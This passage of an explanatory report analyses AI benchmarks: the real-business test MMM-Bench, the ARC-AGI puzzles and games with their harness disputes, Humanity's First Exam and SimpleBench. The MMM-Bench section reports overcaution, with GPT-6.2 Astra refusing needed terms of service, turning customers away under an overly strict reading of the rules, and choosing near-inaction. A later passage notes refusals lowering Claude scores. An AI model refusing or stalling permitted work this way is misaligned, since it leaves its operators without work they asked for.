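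Andon Labs' version is called MMM-Bench, short for Make Me a Million. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) sets out its rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website, a browser and email. The models had to think of something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and give refunds readily. They could not contact strangers to make sales, which ruled out the spam of the September test.

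The businesses ran for 77 hours. On 5 December, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed all fifteen with a loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept the terms of service of websites the businesses needed, and turned customers away because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. The pessimism was correct under these rules, since a model that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen businesses.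 The ranking therefore rewards caution and is weak evidence of a model's ability to build a business.

Fable 5.2 came closest to running real businesses. The one with the most revenue, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, the most of any business. Another sold reports that builders need for energy permits and brought in $316. Together, its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698, an average of roughly $156 spent and $63 earned per sale.

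Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,642. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, the five businesses would have lost about $69 in total instead of $1,013. This gives some support to Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the low rate, because a seller with a true rate of 4 percent would do this badly only about once in a thousand tries. But a website that is three days old and has no reviews may sell to a smaller share of its visitors than an established one, whoever runs it.

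The published losses leave out computing, which could be the largest expense. In the September test, the seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing in 72 hours, or $400 each. At that rate, fifteen businesses would have used about $6,000 worth, more than twice the $2,742 loss shown on the scoreboard. Model prices vary widely, so the true figure may be very different.

A run this short can show that the models did not find a quick profit, but not whether any of the businesses would have made money by January. New businesses often pay for advertising before customers return or recommend them, and 30 November was the Monday after Thanksgiving, when many other sellers advertise. The comparison between models is also uncertain, because the $113 gap between the average losses of Astra and Fable is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Five different business ideas for each model could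 have reversed the order.

### Why real profits lag behind simulated ones

In the simulated shop, the record rose almost thirtyfold between models released twenty months apart. The real businesses differ too much to form a similar series, but the office shop gives a rough estimate of how far real profits lag behind simulated ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already making money on average in the first simulation in February 2025. A newer Claude model lost money in the real office that spring, and by December most weeks there were profitable. The delay was about ten months, during which the tools improved and the customers became friendlier. The transient-gap reading predicts this kind of delay for real-world versions of a task. For a store with rent and staff, or a business started from nothing, we don't yet know how long the delay will be.

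A model's profit in simulation also doesn't seem to predict how well it sells in a real shop. Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth in the simulation but made eleven of the twelve sales in MMM-Bench. GPT-6 Astra held the simulation record for two months, but its successor sold nothing. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the simulation supplies the customers, so it can't measure how well an agent finds them.

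Difficulty finding customers probably explains more of the gap than hostile customers do. Tricksters ruined the newsroom machine, but Luna's store and the fifteen start-ups had hardly any customers. These agents were partly responsible for the low demand, because they chose what to sell. Stocking a shop on a busy street with goods that few people want is a mistake that no Vending-Bench agent can make on the same scale.

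The agents' passivity may add to the problem. The simulation keeps giving a model turns until the year ends, but in a real business hours can pass without a message, and the agent has to decide on its own when to act. Pandey describes this difficulty at Andon Market, and the sleeping agents in the September test are an extreme case. A harness can wake an agent every hour, so this part of the lag should be fairly easy to fix, though the agent still needs a good idea of what to do next.

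Luna and Mona depend on paid staff, an expense that a vending machine doesn't involve, but the staff also keep some of the agents' mistakes from doing harm. Carson ignored poor instructions, and the baristas knew not to put eggs in the oven. Physical work can't fully explain the losses, because Fable's permit-report and translation businesses needed no shop floor and also lost money. GPT-6 Sol's low fees in the simulation suggest that computing costs may fall faster than wages.

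All of these losses are hard to interpret without human comparisons. Many shops run by people also lose money in their first five months, and few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours. Andon Labs could give fifteen people $1,000 each under the MMM-Bench rules and run the test for several months with both the people and the models. If the people also lost about $180 each in the first 77 hours, the published result would be better evidence of the test's difficulty than of the models' weakness.

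## Grid puzzles and puzzle games with measured human baselines

Shop profits are hard to judge because hardly anybody has measured what people would earn, but the ARC Prize Foundation has tested hundreds of people on its puzzles. Its two newer tests include only puzzles that at least two people solved. The foundation also keeps most of its newest puzzles secret, so models can't learn them from walkthroughs as they can with Pokémon. Models have gone from near-total failure to near-perfect scores on all three ARC-AGI tests. This took about five years on the first test and less than six months on the third, where the near-perfect scores depend on the harness.

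### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of grid puzzles. In this invented example, R is a red cell, G is a green cell and a dot is an empty cell.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test

Input     . . .      . G .      . . .      . . .
          R . .      . . .      . . .      . . G
          . . .      . . .      . R .      . . .

Output    . . .      . G .      . R .        ?
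          R R R      . G .      . R .
          . . .      . G .      . R .
```

The first pair suggests that a coloured cell spreads along its row. In the second pair, a green cell spreads down its column, so either the direction depends on the colour, or each cell spreads from the edge it touches to the opposite edge. The third pair rules out colour, because a red cell spreads vertically. The answer is therefore a green line across the middle row.

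Real puzzles have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often require several rules in sequence, or use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. Models receive the grids as numbers, so poor vision matters much less here than in Pokémon.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, but the first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In a game with the code name cd82, a new player might proceed like this:

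1. Press a few keys and watch what happens. One of them turns a bucket.
2. Press another key, which dips the bucket in paint and colours one side of a shape.
3. Turn the bucket, dip again and see the colour appear on a different side.
4. Notice a small picture in the top left corner and guess that the shape should look like it.
5. Turn the bucket to suit the picture, dip, compare, and repeat until the two match.

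By its fourth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out which key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen the paint. It never connected either observation to the picture, and it scored zero.

### Scores on the three tests

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice. It tests commercial models on a *semi-private* set, which it has to send to the developers' servers, and keeps a *private* set for competitions in which programs run offline.

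On ARC-AGI-1, the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved about 5 percent of the semi-private puzzles. The top program in the 2024 competition reached 53.5 percent on the private set by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 preview had scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private set within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5 percent.

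*ARC-AGI-3* credits o3's jump to reasoning before answering, and notes that models that don't do this still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Kamradt was therefore right that larger models alone would not close the gap. But the method they lacked came in one of OpenAI's regular products, and the company released o3 to the public within five months of announcing it.

ARC-AGI-2 took much less time.

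| Date | System | Score | Test set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9% | semi-private | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | private | $0.20 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | semi-private | $30 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | OpenAI's own report | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | semi-private | – |
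| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | semi-private | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | semi-private | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | private | – |

ARC Prize (2025) attributes much of that year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. Poetiq's system worked this way and cost almost 14 times as much per puzzle as Opus 4.5. A year later the method had become much cheaper. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which copies of an open-weight model write and test small programs and another step revises their answers. It scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, running offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics cards.

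Since September 2026, ARC Prize has published two kinds of ARC-AGI-3 scores: those from the *standard harness*, which is the same for every model, and those from the *Provider Adapter*, which uses memory features that a developer built for its own models. The table below combines the launch scores with scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All are for semi-private games.

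| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% (about $10,000) | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
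| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness has changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a reworded prompt that explicitly invites the model to leave itself notes. This may have helped later models a little, but it can't explain a rise from 1.5 to 81.2 percent.

People find both the grid puzzles and the games manageable, but cheaper models still do badly on the games even when they are good at the puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 had shown a similar gap in July.

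### Time from launch to near saturation

ARC Prize set an 85 percent threshold for its grand prize on the grid puzzles. Applying that threshold to all three tests gives the following intervals.

| Test | Launch | First score of at least 85% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3 preview, 20 December 2024 | about 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 395 days |
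| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 25 March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 162 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 25 March 2026 | none by 4 December 2026 | more than 254 days |

The intervals exaggerate a real trend. ARC-AGI-1 attracted much less effort in its early years, when the 2020 competition offered $20,000 in prizes, compared with more than $1 million in 2024. Developers also had a head start on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025. Astra's score came about thirteen and a half months later, roughly as long as ARC-AGI-2 lasted.

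Both readings of the failures correctly predicted part of what happened on these tests. Scores fell close to zero with each new version, as the persistent-limit reading predicted. The best models were solving more than 80 percent of ARC-AGI-2 when they scored half a percent or less on ARC-AGI-3. Models then caught up faster than before, as the transient-gap reading predicted. The catching up is better evidence because ARC Prize designs each test around what current models can't yet do, which partly explains the low scores at launch, but it doesn't control how soon models master the tasks.

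### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

A model gets full marks on ARC-AGI-3 only if it completes the levels in about as few actions as people who succeeded. An action is a key press or click that affects the game, and reasoning doesn't count. If people need *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the level score is

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²).

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a score of 132 percent, but the text gives the maximum as 115 percent. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, for example, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final score is the average over all games. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

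Suppose people need 20 actions on each of five levels, and a model gets through the first four.

| Level | Weight | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The game score is 3.28 / 15, or about 22 percent, although the model completed four of the five levels. The launch scores were far lower. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, which is what a model would get if it completed the first level that efficiently in about one game in thirteen and completed nothing else.

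Squaring the ratio can also make progress look more sudden than it was. A model that completes every level using three times as many actions as people scores 11 percent, and a model that matches people scores 100. But this probably explains little of the rise in 2026. ARC Prize observes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Most of the rise must therefore have come from levels that earlier models couldn't complete at all.

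### Who supplied the human baseline

To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants got no instructions and one attempt at each game, and ARC Prize prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

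*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that humans score 100 percent. People did finish every game, but a typical person would score less. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 estimates the average human score at 40 to 80 percent from the published graphs and calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. That accusation goes too far, because two successes among ten untrained people do show that a game requires no special training. But the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, and ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games without trying.

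An agent may therefore match ordinary human performance with a score far below 100 percent. If momom2's rough range is right, Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard harness was already within it. ARC Prize could settle the question by publishing the average score of all its participants, including those who failed.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the designers thought that a model able to finish a game might still need far more exploration than a person. That prediction still holds for programs that try actions blindly, but it failed for the best language models within six months.

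The result is impressive because the comparison is with successful players, not average ones. But it is a limited measure of efficiency, because pressing a key takes a person almost no effort. People who want to know what a key does will usually just press it, while a model can reason at length before each move without losing points. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but its best run cost about $342 per game, about 27 times the roughly $12.78 per game that ARC Prize paid its participants before bonuses.

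### What went wrong in the spring of 2026

Replays of earlier models show the problems Astra had to overcome. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these replays. The designers wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, coding agents compared it with the models' reasoning, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common error was to see what an action did without working out what it was for, as Opus 4.7 did with the bucket. In another game, cn04, Opus 4.7 discovered by step 23 that it should rotate a piece and then place it. But it mistook overlapping whole shapes for the goal, and by step 60 it was following a progress bar that did not exist.

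The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and mistook the game cd82 for a simulation of falling sand. General knowledge of Pokémon had misled earlier models in a similar way.

Winning a level sometimes reinforced a model's mistake. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus extended this theory into a rule that clicking on a target fills it, and never recovered.

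When the models failed, Opus tended to settle on a wrong explanation and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right explanation but didn't stick with it. In a game built on mirror images, for example, GPT-5.5 noticed the reflection, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations for what it was seeing.

These descriptions are more informative than the scores of 0.18 and 0.43 percent, which alone would suggest that both models were simply lost. ARC Prize published no counts, so it is hard to judge how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a special mode that prompted it to explain itself, so it may have played differently in the scored runs.

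Later models did better at turning observations into rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections and solved five public games that no model had solved before. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it planned "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it would lengthen the colour 8 mechanism and then shorten the colour 10 mechanism.

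In a separate test that let it write code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards and moving patrols. The first found routes, later ones handled combat and patrols, and another compared Astra's predictions with what happened. That last check would probably have exposed Opus 4.7's false theory of clicking. ARC Prize cautions that this run is not comparable with the human runs, because the human participants had no code or scratch pad.

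### Two harnesses and two answers

On the standard harness, a model's reply carries over to the next turn but its hidden reasoning does not, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each setup, with the following scores and costs (to the nearest $1,000).

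| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

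On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter run with no reasoning effort scored 96.7 percent, even though there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep. This suggests that the adapter also helps in another way, probably by keeping a longer record of the game.

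OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score on the public games and cut its output text to a sixth. With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82. No leading model had got past the first level on the standard harness.

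According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent with the two settings, compared with an official score of 7.8 percent. The higher score is from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games used for the official score. A threefold rise to 38.3 percent implies a score of about 13 percent on the public games without the settings. People also disputed whether the official interface for OpenAI's models lacked features that Claude's already had, and Chollet acknowledged a "potential parity issue".

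Given OpenAI's result, some of what looked like poor understanding in the replay analysis may have been lost memory. A model that forgets why it acted is likely to keep changing its theory of a game, as GPT-5.5 did. But lost memory can't explain all of it. In May, ARC Prize tried a harness with memory and tools for running code, and it scored only 5.2 percent on the public games (ARC Prize, *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*). By August, NVIDIA (2026) had used its own agent system to raise Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30 percent to 100 percent. Better memory seems to help most when the model can already work out the rules.

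The case for treating 62.7 percent as Astra's real result is that every model gets the same minimal interface, so differences between scores come from the models. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Deciding what to write down is part of the skill, and outsiders can read the notes but not the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent compares two harnesses as well as two models.

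The argument for accepting the 99.9 percent result is that people playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the adapter gives the model something similar. Nobody designed the adapter for these puzzles. OpenAI offers the same features to customers for any task, and using them made the run cheaper. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that developers would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products.

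The 99.9 percent score is the better measure of whether the test has been solved, because a test of reasoning shouldn't require a player to forget its reasons after every move. The standard scores are more useful for comparing model generations, which requires a single harness. They rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra in eight weeks, a smaller rise than the jump to 99.9 percent but still faster than any on the earlier tests.

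### Training aimed at the test

A high score is weaker evidence of general ability if the developer trained its model on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the two grid tests, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model generate and solve puzzles, check the answers with a program, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After the model has trained on millions of puzzles, even a hidden test contains little that is new to it.

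The clearest evidence that models have already seen ARC-AGI material comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without naming the test or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It had evidently seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, but this doesn't show how much its score rose as a result.

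Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. That is close to Opus 4.5's 37.6 percent, though on a different test set. A model this small can't have much general knowledge, so a score in the thirties can come from specialised training and need not indicate general intelligence. Scores above 90 percent are harder to explain by specialised training alone, but it probably contributed to them.

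Memorisation is much less likely on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and deliberately gave the hidden ones different mechanics. It also rejected games as too similar if one short program could solve both. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games, which would teach it to test the controls, look for a goal and keep good notes. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private collection of puzzle games that a tester named Ning modelled on the 2016 video game *The Witness*. That suggests Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice with similar games, whereas ARC Prize attributes them to stronger logical reasoning.

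Frieder's open-weight system scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training on the test games. But Frieder designed the system for this competition, and one of the selected entries used a model with additional training on recorded play. The result shows that careful engineering can make up for a weaker model, but not that the model itself adapts well to anything new.

Practice with similar games may explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, but a smaller part than on the grid puzzles. Models from three developers passed 97 percent within ten weeks, on games that none of the developers had seen. Even if all three had trained for the genre, their models still had to work out the rules of each hidden game during play. Many of the human participants had presumably played video games before, which would have given them a similar advantage.

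### Why the designers don't call it general intelligence

*ARC-AGI-3* specified in advance that an AI system would beat the test by matching human action efficiency, on average, on private games it had never seen. ARC Prize accepts that Astra "clears this bar" and calls this a major milestone, but does not consider Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that range. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, none of which a shopkeeper can count on.

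ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this is not simply moving the goalposts. The designers' forecasts have a poorer record. Besides their mistaken prediction about action efficiency, they wrote in April 2026 that highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation was still well out of reach for machines. Their claims about what the next models will lack therefore deserve some caution.

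ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether models can come up with new ideas, which the designers call the "invention gap". Many people would also struggle to invent something on request. If ordinary participants do badly on the new test, a low AI score will mean something different from the failures in Pokémon and the grid puzzles, where models did worse than untrained people.

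## Easy questions collected from earlier failures

Another kind of test uses questions that people find easy but some model has missed. Researchers put these questions to newer models many times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this at Google with 544 questions. They measured how often a model answers correctly and whether it does so every time.

### How the researchers chose the questions

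The project began with posts on X and Reddit in which people shared elementary mistakes by leading models. The researchers sorted such mistakes into 23 skills, such as counting objects or reversing a string of letters, and wrote new questions for each skill. They then filtered the questions in five steps:

1. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to miss the question at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple, require no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. This left 321 questions.
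2. The researchers wrote four variants of each question, and every variant had to catch at least one of seven models. Six questions dropped out here.
3. Four people answered each original question with pen and paper. If fewer than three got it right, the whole family of variants went, which left 251 families.
4. An audit for ambiguous pictures, wrong answer keys and similar faults removed another 115.
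5. The researchers cut one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four questions per family.

One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another question asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. One variant of it asks about the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and another asks about the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The consonant variant takes a little more care, although the researchers meant all variants to be equally difficult.

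People answered 90.8 percent of the remaining original questions correctly, usually in about a minute. That figure is inflated because step 3 had already removed every question that people often missed. On one removed question, three of the four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

### One right answer and sixteen

Each model answered every question six times, without tools. To measure the floor, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. That chance is 1 if the model got all six right, 1/3 if it got five right, and 1/15 if it got four right. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

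The main comparison covers 18 models, and the researchers also ran 11 older ones. The table shows some of both.

| Model | Release (2026) | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision families only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | by April | 83.6% | 43.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 84.5% | 51.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
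| GPT-6 Astra | September | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7 to 18.6 percent. Refusals count as failures, which lowered some Claude models' scores by a few points.

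Twelve of the 18 models beat the human figure of 90.8 percent on a single try. Nobody asked people to answer each question 16 times, so the data don't show that people are still more reliable. The nearest comparison uses four answers per question. All four people were right on 63 percent of the original questions, while the five best models were right all four times on 94 to 98 percent of questions. This comparison favours the models, because four different people will disagree more than one person would on four tries. Still, these questions are harder for people than the test's name suggests.

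### Errors that repeat

If a model is right on 97 percent of tries and its errors are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86.

If a model had a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would give the 16 right answers the test requires only about 61 percent of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The best five models averaged 86 percent, so their errors must fall repeatedly on the same questions.

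The averages for the best five models show where the errors cluster.

| | If errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers to one question, all right | 0.969^4 ≈ 88% | 95.5% |
| All four questions in a family, given the 95.5% | 0.955^4 ≈ 83% | 85.8% |

A model that misses a question once is likely to miss it again, but a miss is a weak predictor of whether it will miss the question's variants. Different models also tend to miss the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total.

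GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case, with results that hardly vary between tries. It got 97.9 percent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right all four times, a difference of about two questions. It nearly always gets the same dozen or so questions wrong and almost always answers the rest correctly.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the best ones solve every family of questions at least once. But that measure is very lenient, since a model gets credit for a family with a single right answer in 16 tries at four different questions. Astra's remaining errors look more like small blind spots than occasional lapses. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always misses and about half from questions that it sometimes misses.

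Some of the blind spots may be faults in the test. An AI-assisted audit judged about 3 percent of the wrong answers to be possibly correct. Faulty questions matter most for the best model because it makes few other errors. The four people never saw the variants, so it is unclear how many of them would have solved the one that 15 models failed.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published in October, presents another visual test with similar examples. One example is a photograph of law books with the question of whether two more would fit on the shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5 got the question wrong three times out of three, and so did GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company chose its examples for display, so they don't show how common such errors are.

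### Vision is the main weakness

About 73 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading a picture. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23 percent). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another developer put the share of misread pictures at 72 percent. Because 58 percent of the questions include a picture, many errors would have involved vision even if those questions were no harder than the rest. But the shares imply that picture questions produced at least about twice as many errors per question as text questions.

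More than half of the counting errors were near misses. Models repeatedly had trouble with objects that partly hide each other, such as keys bunched on a ring. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model either gave the answer to a familiar riddle even though the question had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise.

More reasoning helps little with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical and symbolic families with all 16 answers right from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, but the share of vision families only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. A model can check its arithmetic by working through it again, but if it has misread the picture, more reasoning starts from the same mistake.

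People showed the opposite pattern. Across all 315 original questions, they did best on vision, at 84 percent, and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76 percent. This makes the models' visual mistakes look stranger than their other mistakes.

Vision, the weakness that held Claude back in Pokémon, is still the largest weakness on this test, but new releases have improved it quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right in 62.4 percent of vision families, twice the figure for Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Astra is less certain, because the test has only 51 vision families and the two margins of error overlap.

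### Two years of SimpleBench

SimpleBench, an older collection of easy questions, has tested models since 2024. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. The designers intended the questions to be hard for the models of the day. Each has six options, so guessing scores about 17 percent. All of the questions are text, so poor vision can't explain a low score.

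| Model | Release | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| People | – | 83.7% |

The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI records, lists the Fable 5 score as the new best, 2.3 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The website Tabbit gives the Fable 5.1 score and puts GPT-6 Astra Pro almost level with it, at 86.5 percent. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in its claim about human reasoning.

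Models went from guessing to roughly the human level in two years, though GPT-5.1 scored 53.2 percent, below GPT-5's 56.7. It is too early to say that models have passed people. Fable 5.1 is only 2.9 points ahead of the human baseline, which comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance alone gives that baseline a standard error of about 2.5 points. The published model score is also an average over five runs, so it doesn't show whether the worst results improved too.

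### What selection does to the scores

Tests like these can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Suppose a model misses one simple question in a thousand. Someone who tries 100,000 such questions will find about 100 failures, and a test of only those 100 would make the model look hopeless. The same selection occurs in expert-level tests. The University of Sydney (2026) says models first scored low on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 graduate-level questions, because its designers rejected any question a leading AI could answer.

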